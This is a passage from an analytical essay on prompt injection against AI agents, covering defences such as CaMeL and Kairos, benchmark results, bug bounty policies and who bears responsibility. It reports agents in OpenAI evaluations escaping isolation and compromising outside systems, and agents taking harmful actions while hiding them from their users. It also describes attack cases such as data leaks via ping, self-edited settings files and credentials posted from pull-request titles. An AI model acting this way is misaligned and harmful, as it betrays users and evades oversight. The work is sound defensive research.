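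| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Repeating the user's task after untrusted text | 44.6% | 87.6% | 63.7% |
| Classifier that looks for planted instructions | 9.5% | 40.1% | 24.0% |
| Progent (a model writes rules for tool calls) | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
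| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |

CaMeL stopped almost every attack, but the agent completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as it did without a defense. *SecureClaw* (2026) reported a similar result from a separate run: none of the 629 attacks succeeded, and CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks.

The fixed plan and the labels contribute differently to these results. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports tests of CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policy checks on and off. In 97 of the 144 task-attack pairs, the attack needs a tool or file that no sensible plan for the task would include, so fixing the plan should be enough to defeat it. With MiMo-v2.5 as the model, 4 of 382 attacks succeeded with the checks off, and none of 357 succeeded with them on. However, the agent completed 18 of 48 ordinary runs with the checks on, compared with 34 with them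 off.

The labels may be more worthwhile than those figures suggest, because the attacks came from a fixed collection. Attackers who knew about the fixed plan would change the data instead of trying to add steps, as in Bob's case. A fixed plan can also be too permissive. In one successful attack, the user had told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose which tools the agent used.

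The 38.0% figure also overstates the loss for an agent whose user is available to approve actions. Hempel and colleagues let nobody approve blocked actions, so a task failed whenever CaMeL would have stopped to ask. Kolluri and colleagues object to this kind of comparison because it tests the secure agent without human help against an undefended agent that acts as if someone had approved everything. They propose counting how often an agent has to ask for approval. On AgentDojo, even a basic labeling system reduced these requests by up to a third without lowering the completion rate, because the application could identify which actions were safe without asking.

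CaMeL has other drawbacks. Hempel and colleagues, citing the CaMeL paper, report that it uses about 2.8 times as many input tokens as an ordinary agent. Its planner also has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing that output, so developers must document every tool's output format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to groups of agents, calls this documentation a modest, one-time job. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that CaMeL's policies apply to individual steps and cannot naturally express a requirement about a whole run, such as that the agent eventually takes a certain action.

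The enforcement code can also have bugs. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL labels a variable as secret when a secret condition causes the program to change it, but not when the condition causes the program to leave it unchanged, even though the unchanged variable can also reveal the secret. They also found that inserting untrusted text into a longer string made CaMeL treat it as trusted. These are ordinary application vulnerabilities, and a developer can fix them without changing the model.

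### Later designs that lose fewer tasks

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), from Microsoft, introduced FIDES, a more flexible system. Its planner chooses one step at a time and normally sees only the names of variables that hold untrusted text. It can read a variable's text, but everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted, which restricts the tools it can use without approval.

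Kolluri and colleagues built an agent called Prudentia on top of FIDES. Prudentia shows the planner the labels and policies so that it can avoid opening untrusted text unnecessarily. It can also ask the user to endorse data, that is, declare it trusted. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. On AgentDojo, Prudentia reduced requests to the user by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES. However, a user who endorses an email has to spot anything malicious in it before seeing what the agent will do.

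Garby and colleagues let the planner itself endorse certain data, but only while it is writing the program and has seen nothing from outside. Their agent, Randori, first tests its program on simulated tools, so it can correct mistakes without exposure to real messages. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of the ordinary banking runs, twice the share that CaMeL completed with policies on. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Machine-checked proofs for the interpreter rule out labelling errors of the kind Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL, but they don't establish whether the planner was right to endorse something.

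Kairos runs the agent in a small virtual machine, and every change to the user's files and every network request must pass a monitor outside it. The monitor releases an action if a written policy shows that its contents come from trusted sources. It can also hold an action while the agent continues working on a copy of the files. Hempel and colleagues give the example of a setup guide that tells a coding agent to install a script that runs whenever the user saves a version of the code. Many projects legitimately need such scripts, so the monitor holds this one while the agent carries on. When the script runs, it tries to send the user's private key to a stranger. The monitor refuses that request, and the script is then easy to recognise as malicious and discard.

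In these tests, another language model decided whether to allow the actions on hold. When Hempel and colleagues removed that model and refused every action the policy could not clear, attacks succeeded about as rarely as before, but the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks. Kairos's security therefore came mainly from fixed rules, while letting the model make exceptions restored its usefulness. That model reads untrusted text and can itself be manipulated. When an attacker rewrote each injection over six rounds, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent. AgentDojo's tools are simulated, so the experiment tested the decision rules more than the virtual machine.

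Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to restrict. A tool for sending email has a clear purpose, but a mouse click may log in or delete a file depending on what is on the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program with many branches for the screens the agent might encounter, and kept up to 57% of the performance of the best models. An attacker could still lead the agent into the wrong branch. One attack disguised an advertisement as a request to accept cookies, and the plan included clicking such requests.

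*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives each branch its own limits, such as which sites it may contact and which values it may submit. The system checks the web requests that clicks produce instead of the clicks themselves. It stopped every attack on the paper's own benchmark and kept 97% of ordinary performance, while 87.8% of a shared set of attacks succeeded against the earlier design.

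### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and security companies, makes a general case for such designs. It argues that developers should treat the model the way an operating system treats a program it runs, as something that might do anything, and that fixed rules outside the model should decide which of its requests go ahead. Better training can reduce the burden on these rules, but security should not depend on it. Under the paper's definitions, a forbidden action that the application blocks is not a security violation, even if the model was completely fooled.

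This design recommendation doesn't by itself settle where the flaw lies. An engineer may reasonably plan for brakes to fail and still consider failed brakes defective. But a developer who has read the suppliers' warnings chooses the application's permissions knowing that the model may follow instructions from strangers.

The paper draws on five principles, one of which is least privilege. Tamper resistance means that the untrusted part can't alter the code or settings that restrain it. Complete mediation means that every request goes through the check. Secure information flow restricts where sensitive data may end up, even after an agent has had legitimate access to it. The last principle is that people are fallible, so a design should account for users who approve the wrong thing and administrators who set the wrong policy.

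The paper then examines eleven real attacks on agents to determine which principles each one violated. Amp, a coding agent, lacked tamper resistance because it could edit its own settings file, so an attacker could have it add a malicious command to the list of those that run without approval. Devin, another coding agent, had a tool for making a local web server public. A malicious page got it to start a server that offered all its files and then to publish the address. Claude Code's developers required approval for many commands that could send data to unknown servers but overlooked `ping`, which tests whether another computer responds. `ping` looks up a computer's name before contacting it, so an attacker could have the agent leak a secret by putting it in the name.

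In cases like these, the developers could have made the settings file read-only and required approval for `ping`. Either change would have worked however the attack was worded and whichever model the application used, which is good evidence for Thacker's view. The attackers didn't need to break into anything, because the applications had already given the agents enough access.

But the analysis is retrospective. The authors knew how each attack worked when they chose the defence, whereas the developers of Claude Code would have had to think of `ping` beforehand. Nobody rebuilt the products with the proposed defences and attacked them again, or measured how many ordinary tasks the defences would block. The paper says only that the principles could have prevented the attacks "if realized", and calls several of the defences incomplete or unsolved. For the attack on ChatGPT's Operator, which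 copied personal details from one website to another, it rejects requiring approval for every page visit as too burdensome and describes the better alternative as an open problem.

The choice of cases also limits what the analysis can show. Ten of the eleven come from the blog of one researcher, Johann Rehberger, who specialises in this kind of attack. He also co-wrote an earlier version of the analysis, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues' *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025). The cases are successful attacks on products with powerful tools, so they can't show what share of all attacks better permissions would stop. According to the paper's summary, all eleven violate secure information flow, so that principle does little to distinguish one cause from another. The analysis also doesn't address whether a more resistant model would have stopped the same attacks.

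The paper discusses one failure with no outside attacker, which is a harder test of the position. During OpenAI's internal evaluations, with some of the models' usual safeguards off, agents that were supposed to work in isolation escaped through a shared service for downloading software packages. They then compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response to the possible objection that rules outside the model can't contain a capable one, the paper argues that these rules were incomplete, because the package service could make requests that the agents could not make directly. That diagnosis is fair, but it means the protection depends on the developer knowing every indirect route.

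### Objections to relying on permissions

One objection is that people want agents to handle jobs nobody has specified in advance, and such jobs need broad authority. *AgentDyn* (2026) provides evidence for this by testing agents on open-ended tasks, where they have to work out what to do as they go. In the figures that Hempel and colleagues reproduce from it, an agent defended by Progent completed 6.7% of these tasks when there was no attack, compared with 53.3% for an undefended agent. Hempel and colleagues left CaMeL out of this comparison because it fixes its plan before the task begins.

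Some designers accept limits on what an agent can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (quoted in Willison, 2025) describes patterns that deliberately stop agents "from solving arbitrary tasks". The paper presents this as a good trade, and for an assistant that only summarises mail it probably is. For open-ended work, the best alternative is Kairos, which completed 51.7% of AgentDyn's tasks, nearly as many as the undefended agent. Under attack it completed only 37.1%, compared with 55.5% for the undefended agent, because later steps often depended on actions that the monitor was holding. Broad authority therefore seems compatible with outside control, though the agent completes fewer tasks under attack and a model makes some of the decisions.

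A related objection is that nobody knows how to write the policies. A phone app does roughly the same things every day, so its developer can list its permissions once. The permissions an agent needs change with each request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The right policy lets the agent only open that page and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the policy has to change, but by now the agent has read text that strangers may have written. Clearing its memory would be safe but would lose useful context.

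Even a simple policy can have gaps. *The Same Zero* describes a check on where data was going that looked for fields with names such as "recipient" and "to". AgentDojo's email tool uses "recipients", "cc" and "bcc", so the check missed them. A developer could ask a language model to write the policies, but then a model's judgement again determines what the agent may do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concedes that nobody can yet verify that a formal policy matches what a user meant in ordinary language. But it argues that written rules still have advantages over training, because people can read and test them and, if the enforcement code works, making a rule stricter never reopens a hole it had closed. Adding the missing field names, for example, would have fixed the email check.

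User approval may help with both problems, and Thacker proposes it as a fix for all three of his bugs, but people who see many requests stop reading them. Willison, discussing CaMeL, mentions that Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. One of the eleven attacks, on the code editor Cursor, worked only where the developer using it had turned approval off or chosen a mode that rarely requires it. Labels make approval more useful by limiting requests to actions that the application can't clear on its own. But a developer who relies on approval for every message has moved much of the responsibility to the user.

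A more basic problem, raised in *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026), is that least privilege limits what an agent can do but doesn't check whether a permitted action suits its task. One author went through all 45 injected tasks in AgentDojo and WASP, a similar benchmark, and thought of a plausible legitimate reason for each. One attack sends a user's passport and bank details to an outside address, which the user might want for a visa application. Another makes a stranger the owner of a software project, which a company might do when it hires a new technical lead. *Bounded Agents* (2026) found 14 cases in its own AgentDojo tests where the attack used the same type of action as the user's task, so a rule based on action type could not tell them apart.

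Siu and colleagues still see a role for permissions. They want the application to check four things at every step: who gave the command, whether the agent's overall goal is authorised, whether this action serves the goal, and whether the data may go where it is going. CaMeL roughly handles the first by separating the planner from outside text, and labels help with the last. The other two require judging what the user wanted. Siu and colleagues admit that this means inferring intentions, and note that existing systems often use language models to do it.

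Most of the attacks that defeat the best designs exploit tasks in which the user has told the agent to do what a document says. In both successful attacks on Randori, the user told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, after an attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. The attacks that still worked against Kairos exploited the same kind of task. A developer can block all payments based on untrusted files, and when Garby and colleagues removed Randori's ability to endorse data, the attack failed. But then the agent can't pay genuine bills either. If the agent is to pay only genuine bills, somebody has to read each one and decide whether to believe it.

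## Telling the two causes apart

When an agent pays a forged bill, the model requests the payment and the application makes it. Nobody can tell from the loss alone how much each contributed. Researchers can learn more by testing different models in the same application, or by changing the application around the same model, and they have run large experiments of both kinds.

### The chance of a loss

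An attack on the email assistant succeeds only if the attacker's text reaches the model, the model then requests the attacker's action, and the application carries out the request. For one attempt,

chance of loss = reach × obedience rate × execution rate

where reach is the probability that the text gets to the model at all. Each rate counts only the attempts that passed the step before, so the product is exact. For an assistant whose user asks about new mail, reach is close to 1 unless a spam filter removes the message.

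Call the chance of loss on one attempt p. If every attempt has the same chance, whatever happened on the others, then an attacker who makes n attempts succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose every email reaches the model and the application carries out every request. At an obedience rate of 1%, the probability that at least one of 100 emails succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. At 0.1% it is 10%, but an attacker can get back to 63% by sending 1,000 emails. If the application never sends mail to strangers, the execution rate for that action is zero, and the attack will fail by that route however many emails the attacker sends. The attacker may still get the summary out through an automatically loaded image, which has its own execution rate.

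A developer who blocks nine in ten malicious requests reduces successful attacks as much as a supplier who cuts the rate at which the model obeys malicious instructions from 1% to 0.1%. Because the model's obedience rate and the rate at which the application lets requests through multiply, it makes little sense to say that the model caused, for example, 70% of a loss.

The formula for repeated attempts relies heavily on the attempts being independent. In a test from Anthropic's May 2026 system card, the document it published with Claude Opus 4.8, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 tasks that the model carried out through a computer's screen. On average, 7.14% of attempts succeeded. If that chance had applied equally to every task, the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded at least once on all 14, but it did so on only seven. Some tasks were easy to attack, while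 on others every attempt failed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a similar pattern. A strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%.

The assumption can also make an agent look too safe. An attacker who sees why one email failed can write a better one or, if the application blocks mail to strangers, ask for something it allows. An execution rate measured on one attack may therefore not hold for the next. But repeated attempts also give the defender more chances to notice.

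Willison describes a public test of an agent similar to the email assistant. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to extract a secret from it. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded. Even if the attempts were independent, that result is compatible with a true success rate as high as one in 2,000. The test also doesn't show what protected the secret, because Irarrázaval had written rules into the prompt against revealing credentials or running commands from emails, and Anthropic had trained the model to resist injection.

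### The same application with different models

In *Breaking Agent Backbones*, Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) isolated the model's part by freezing ten applications at the moment of an attack. A model receives the whole conversation at each step, so they could save that text, insert an attack and give the result to any model. They call each frozen state a threat snapshot and the benchmark built from them b³. Each application came in three versions. One had a minimal system prompt, another had a stricter prompt and sometimes more harmless data, and the third kept the minimal prompt but added a check by the same model.

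In an online game, 947 people tried to break the applications. They produced 194,331 distinct attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded, and the team kept the 210 strongest. The team then tested each of 34 models with 21 attacks on every version of every application, repeating each attack five times, for a total of 3,150 trials per model. A scoring function rated each output from 0 to 1 by how far it achieved the attacker's aim.

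Letting a model reason before answering usually improved its score, except in the smallest models. Size alone made no meaningful difference. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was the most secure in all three versions. The two models that ranked highest on an index of agents' general ability came only 8th and 14th for security. Haiku's lead under each defence suggests that the benchmark measures something about the models themselves. But the ranking changed with the type of task, so a single obedience rate isn't enough to describe a model.

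The experiment does not isolate the model completely, because Bazinska and colleagues accessed the commercial models through the suppliers' services, which may add filters. The benchmark also includes attacks that users type in themselves. It stops at the model's output, so it does not measure reach or execution.

Bazinska and colleagues say that an "LLM vulnerability" occurs when an attacker who controls part of what the model reads can manipulate its output or alter what the agent does. They describe such vulnerabilities as "insecure features rather than bugs to be patched", because the model's usefulness depends on its ability to follow instructions. Their formal condition is very broad. It requires only that the attack change the model's output, so a model that warned its user about a suspicious email would count as vulnerable. The benchmark's scores are more informative because they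 depend on whether the attacker got what they wanted.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that tested indirect injection more directly. In it, 464 participants attacked 13 models in prepared conversations. Each participant filled in one piece of outside text and knew which action to provoke. In one scenario, a user asks for urgent emails, and a marketing message has to make the agent mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. An attack usually counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it.

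Of 271,588 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 17-fold difference with the applications held fixed. These rates understate how often the models took the harmful action, because an attempt counted as a success only if the model also hid the action. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about half of those. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took it in 1% to 3%. Participants chose their own targets, which could have distorted the comparison, but most models faced a similar number of attackers.

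The kind of application mattered too, though less. Across all models, 4.82% of attacks succeeded against agents that called tools, 3.13% against those that operated a computer through its screen, and 2.51% against coding agents. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, and Gemini did in all 37.

Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others, whereas attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. One template, in which the attacker tells the model that it is inside a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models with small changes. Dziemian and colleagues treat this as evidence of a weakness common to language models and call for defences outside them. That seems right, but the models also differ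 enough that a developer's choice of supplier matters.

General ability explained little of the difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on a test of scientific knowledge, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues attribute robustness mainly to the model family and its training, and say the 2025 results of ART, a similar competition, support this. The evidence on reasoning is less settled, since Bazinska and colleagues note that their result contradicts ART's. By July 2026, Anthropic had stopped reporting ART results because its models scored at or near the maximum.

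Newer competitions have supplied harder attacks. Anthropic's September 2026 system card reports results on 1,804 attacks that had transferred well between models, from tests by Gray Swan, the security company that runs the competitions. An attacker allowed 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Claude Fable 5.1, 4.8% against Claude Opus 5, 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% against most other models. In July, the rate for Opus 5 was 2.0% on an earlier set of 1,130 attacks. The two Opus 5 results aren't strictly comparable because the September test also passed some requests to older models, but how often a model obeys an attack clearly depends on the attack as well as the model.

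### The same model with different safeguards

Anthropic's system cards also report rates for the same model with and without added safeguards. Anthropic's probes inspect tool results on their way to the model and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. In some products, a setting called auto mode adds a classifier that acts later and lowers the execution rate by blocking dangerous tool calls.

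For the May 2026 card, professional attackers developed injections against Claude Opus 4.7 in 129 simulated web environments. Anthropic then tried these injections on four models, with ten attempts in each environment. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the models reasoned before answering.

| Model | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.7% | 23.6% |
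| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.0% | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.9% | 2.4% |

Without safeguards, attacks succeeded nearly nine times as often against the weakest model as against the strongest. Safeguards halved the rate for Sonnet 4.6 and cut it by a factor of about sixty for Opus 4.8. Mythos Preview was the safest model without safeguards, but Opus 4.8 was the safest with them. A developer who assumed that safeguards would reduce every model's rate by the same factor would have chosen the wrong model. The reductions may differ because the attacks that get past some models are easier for the safeguards to catch.

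By July, auto mode had reduced the rate for Opus 4.8 to 0.08%, a single success. In the same test, Anthropic reported a rate of 29.7% for Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards and zero with auto mode.

In an earlier test of Anthropic's Chrome extension, better safeguards mattered more than the choice of model. Anthropic measured attack success rates of 8.0% to 13.8% across four models without safeguards. The original safeguards barely changed these rates, but improved ones cut them to 1.4% to 2.4%.

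Safeguards work less well in some settings. On the 14 screen-based tasks, they reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 only from 7.14% to 5.11%, and the number of tasks on which at least one attack succeeded rose from seven to eight. VentureBeat reports that no attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in a restricted coding environment, but 17.8% of single attempts did when the model worked through a graphical interface. After 200 attempts, the success rate in the graphical interface was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

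A better attacker can change the comparison again. For the September card, Gray Swan trained a stronger version of its automated attacker and ran it on 40 coding scenarios. Anthropic reports that success against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% with the old attacker to 90.93% with the new one, and that probes reduced the new attacker's success to 18.21%. Against Claude Sonnet 5, the new attacker succeeded 19.47% of the time without probes and 15.76% with them. Switching from Opus 5 to Sonnet 5 was therefore about as effective as adding probes to Opus 5, and doing both was only slightly better than doing either. The attacker had trained on the same scenarios and had 200 attempts at each, so an ordinary attacker should expect much lower success rates.

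It isn't always clear which model a published attack success rate describes. When a request to Fable 5.1 looks related to hacking, a classifier passes it to the older Opus 4.8. With the original attacker, 9.26% of coding attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded, but Opus 4.8 had answered 95% of the requests. None of the attacks succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, though those may have been easier cases. Nearly all the measured compliance with attacks came from Opus 4.8, which the application had chosen. The classifier was a safeguard against misuse, but it had apparently made the product easier to attack through its tools.

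These experiments also can't show what strict permissions would achieve, because probes and classifiers make judgements that an attacker may be able to influence. Fixed rules such as CaMeL's test the application's role more cleanly, though they also blocked many ordinary tasks.

### Four tests of responsibility

Measurements can show how much a change helps, but deciding who should have made it requires a rule about responsibility. The obvious rule is to ask whether the attack would have failed without a particular flaw. Removing either flaw would have protected the email assistant, because setting either rate to zero makes their product zero. By this test, both flaws are causes, and there is no reason to choose between them. Supporters of either position can use the test to argue that they are right if they apply it to only one flaw.

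Another test is whether the flaw can be fixed independently of other flaws. The CVE Program uses a version of this test in its counting rules. A recent repair by Anthropic shows how the test favours classing a flaw as an application vulnerability. Anthropic had restricted the web-fetching tool in its Claude chat product to addresses that the user had entered or a search had returned, in order to prevent leaks. Willison explains that the tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site that got the model to spell out the user's name by following links one letter at a time, and also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic fixed the flaw by no longer letting the tool follow such links, which did not require making the model harder to manipulate.

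The email assistant's developer can do something similar by disabling the sending tool while the assistant summarises mail. The supplier can reduce obedience through training, but no model in the competition reached zero obedience. By this test, the vulnerability is in the application. The answer is less clear for an assistant that has to reply to strangers, since its developer can't disable sending. Fixing one assistant also doesn't make the model any less obedient in other developers' assistants.

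A test from the economics of accidents assigns responsibility to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. For an assistant that only summarises, that is almost certainly the developer, because removing a permission the task doesn't need costs far less than training a more resistant model. However, a supplier's improvement protects every application that uses the model, so it may be cheaper overall if thousands of developers would otherwise have to make their own fixes. If the assistant has to send replies, the developer's cheapest option may be to switch models or turn on the supplier's safeguards.

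Asking the user for approval is a poor safeguard, even though it is easy for the developer to add. Willison describes a study, published by Anthropic, in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent. Partway through each session, one permission request was replaced by a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of such commands. People reading outgoing emails might do better, but a developer shouldn't assume so.

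The remaining test is whose stated promise was broken. A company that sells an email assistant as safe for confidential mail breaks its promise when the assistant leaks a summary. The model supplier may have promised the developer much less. OpenAI warns that the problem is unsolved, and Anthropic publishes its models' failure rates. But suppliers sometimes make stronger claims. Before Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, its coding agent, Cat Wu of Anthropic told Willison that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". Anthropic later reported that an outside tester, Trajectory Labs, had made 720 attempts against three Anthropic models in auto mode without success. Someone who relied on those claims and then lost data would have a reasonable complaint against Anthropic.

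Under this test, a supplier can benefit more from cautious wording than from cautious design. Publishing a warning reduces what the supplier has promised without making its model safer. The user may also never have seen the warning, because it was addressed to developers.

For the assistant that only summarises, the repair and cost tests both point to the developer, and the promises test usually does too. For the assistant that replies, the repair test is inconclusive and the cost test may point to the supplier, but the developer may still be the only party that promised the user anything. The repair and cost tests seem more useful for preventing the next attack, because they identify someone who can do something about it. The promises test matters more when someone has to compensate the user.

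### Harm without an obeyed instruction

In August 2026, Rehberger, the researcher behind most of the eleven attacks described earlier, found an attack on Claude Code running Opus 5 in auto mode. Willison (2026) reports Rehberger's claim that it works 80% of the time. The agent brought in files from an outside source and then ran ordinary-looking code. That code loaded and ran a hostile file that the agent had not noticed among the others.

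Willison first discussed this as a prompt injection. Three days later he accepted a reader's objection that the model had never followed a malicious instruction from the website, and called it "more of a confused environment attack". The obedience rate was therefore zero, and the formula for the email assistant would have predicted no loss, because it covers only harm that begins when the model obeys an instruction. This harm began with a mistake about what a piece of code would do.

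The usual argument for blaming the model doesn't apply, because training it to ignore planted commands would not have helped. The model failed to foresee what the code would load, but a human programmer could easily make the same mistake. The usual argument for blaming the application applies somewhat better. Rehberger recommends running unattended coding agents in an isolated environment with restricted network access and no passwords or keys to steal. Those limits would reduce the damage whatever led the agent to run the hostile code. But running code is a coding agent's job, and auto mode had checked the agent's actions and allowed them.

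In a few runs, the model noticed the compromise and tried to stop the hostile program, but auto mode blocked the command.

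## Who accepts the report and who has to fix the flaw

When a researcher reports an attack on an agent, the company that receives the report decides whether there is a flaw to fix. Many companies pay outsiders for such reports through bug bounty programmes, whose rules show what each company will take responsibility for. The largest AI companies agree on more than the argument between Thacker and Miessler might suggest. They generally accept an injection report if the attack could harm somebody other than the attacker, and seldom accept one just because the model followed the injected instructions.

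### Microsoft rates the consequences

Microsoft introduced a severity classification for AI systems in 2023. *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* explained that Microsoft would count an outsider's insertion of text into a prompt as a vulnerability only if the text substantially changed the model's behaviour, for example by switching it to a completely different task. Severity depended on how the product used the model's response. If only the attacker saw the manipulated response, Microsoft did not treat the attack as an in-scope vulnerability.

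Microsoft's current classification puts prompt injection in a category called inference manipulation, which covers attacks that change a model's response to a particular request without changing the model itself. Microsoft now defines prompt injection as injecting instructions that cause unintended output "resulting in a specific security impact". Its example is a model that wrongly gives text from an untrusted source priority over the system prompt, which is the failure that Wallace and colleagues tried to train out of OpenAI's models. The rating depends on what the attack allows. If an attacker can steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, the flaw is Critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything and Important if the victim has to click on something. Below these, the table lists attacks that only influence the model's output.

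The attack on the email assistant fits this scheme fairly well. The victim asks for a summary but doesn't click anything, so Microsoft would have to decide whether an ordinary request counts as interaction. The attack on the log reviewer is harder to place, and the scheme fits it badly. It steals nothing and triggers no privileged action, so it seems to belong with the attacks that only influence output, even though it could hide an intrusion into a whole company.

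The rules of Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised in October 2026, set awards for these ratings. A Critical case of inference manipulation earns up to $8,000, compared with $12,000 for information disclosure and $30,000 for code injection. A report that qualifies for several awards earns the highest, so a researcher who steals data through an injection has a reason to present the result as information disclosure. Injections that affect only the attacker and leaks of the system prompt typically earn nothing.

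### Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* used to distinguish security vulnerabilities, which were loopholes that required a fix, from abuse risks, which were often inherent to useful features. Google would usually keep such a feature and add protections against large-scale misuse. An agent that reads email from strangers could fit either description.

In October 2025 Google started a reward programme only for AI products. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the programme puts rewards for abuse and security issues in one table, so the size of a payment no longer depends on that distinction. The article says the programme excludes jailbreaks, alignment problems and prompt injections. The exclusion can't cover every prompt injection, because OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters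 up to $30K* gives two of Google's own examples of qualifying bugs, and both involve prompt injection. In one, an indirect injection makes Google Home unlock a door. In the other, an injection summarises all of someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker. Google pays for the harmful action and excludes injections that users type into their own sessions.

OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty in March for issues that pose real risks "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". These include third-party text that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak data or take a harmful action. OpenAI will therefore pay for an attack like the one on the email assistant without having to class it as a security vulnerability. It keeps a separate programme for conventional security flaws, and its staff may move reports between the two. The new programme excludes jailbreaks,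 though OpenAI sometimes runs private campaigns on particular kinds.

OpenAI also requires the hijacking to work at least 50% of the time. tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026), a blog post on designing such programmes, argues that a threshold like this excludes most real findings when the software behaves differently from one run to the next. Its example is an injection that succeeds 8% of the time. If attempts are independent, an attacker who sends nine such emails has a better than even chance of at least one success. A threshold helps staff confirm that an attack works and later that a repair has stopped it, but they could use a lower one and repeat the attack more times. As suppliers make their models obey injected instructions less often, fewer attacks will reach 50%, and those that fall short may still be worth an attacker's time.

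Anthropic's May 2026 public policy covers vulnerabilities in its infrastructure and code. It excludes problems with the content of the model's responses, such as jailbreaks and hallucinations, and gives a separate email address for those. The policy doesn't mention prompt injection, which could fall into either category. For example, when planted text makes Claude Code run a command, the model has given a bad response and the code has acted on it.

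Anthropic does hold the user responsible for one related risk. When a user turns on a mode that accepts all of Claude Code's edits automatically, the agent can change any file in its working directory, and other software on the machine may then run those files. Holding the user responsible is reasonable if they are an experienced programmer who understood the choice, but less so if they only wanted fewer interruptions.

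Reports by the researcher Aonan Guan show how three of these companies handled similar attacks. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes how Guan hijacked agents that work on GitHub projects. To attack Anthropic's code reviewer, he put instructions in the title of a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code. Claude followed them and included secret credentials in its output, which the application posted as a public comment. To attack GitHub's Copilot agent, he put the instructions in a comment that people reading the page would not see.

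All three companies paid him, though Google did not disclose the amount. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, first dismissed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce, then paid $500. Anthropic raised its severity rating for the flaw from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10, paid $100, and added to the security advice in its documentation. Its current policy offers $100 for reports that lead only to documentation changes. Anthropic evidently thought the flaw was serious, but much of its response was advice to developers on using the tool more safely.

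### The dispute over Russell's Copilot reports

In January 2026 John Russell, a security engineer, published an account of four problems he had reported to Microsoft, which had declined to treat them as vulnerabilities. According to a summary by TecnetOne, a technology services company, Russell used direct and indirect prompt injection to make Copilot reveal its system prompt. He also uploaded forbidden types of file by encoding them as plain text, which Copilot could then turn back into the original file, and ran commands in the isolated Linux environment that Copilot uses.

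Microsoft closed the cases, saying they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities" (quoted by HackingPassion, a security blog). It applied its published severity criteria and said none of the reported behaviour crossed a security boundary. It said the effects stayed within the user's own session, and Russell had not accessed anyone else's data or gained new privileges.

Some security specialists agreed, and pointed out that language models in general can't reliably separate instructions from data. Russell replied that Anthropic's Claude had refused the same inputs. He said this showed that Microsoft had failed to validate Copilot's inputs, and that the behaviour was not an unavoidable limit of the technology. Another specialist described a related case in which invisible text in a Word document made Copilot behave erratically and crash. In that case, one person could write the document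 and another could open it.

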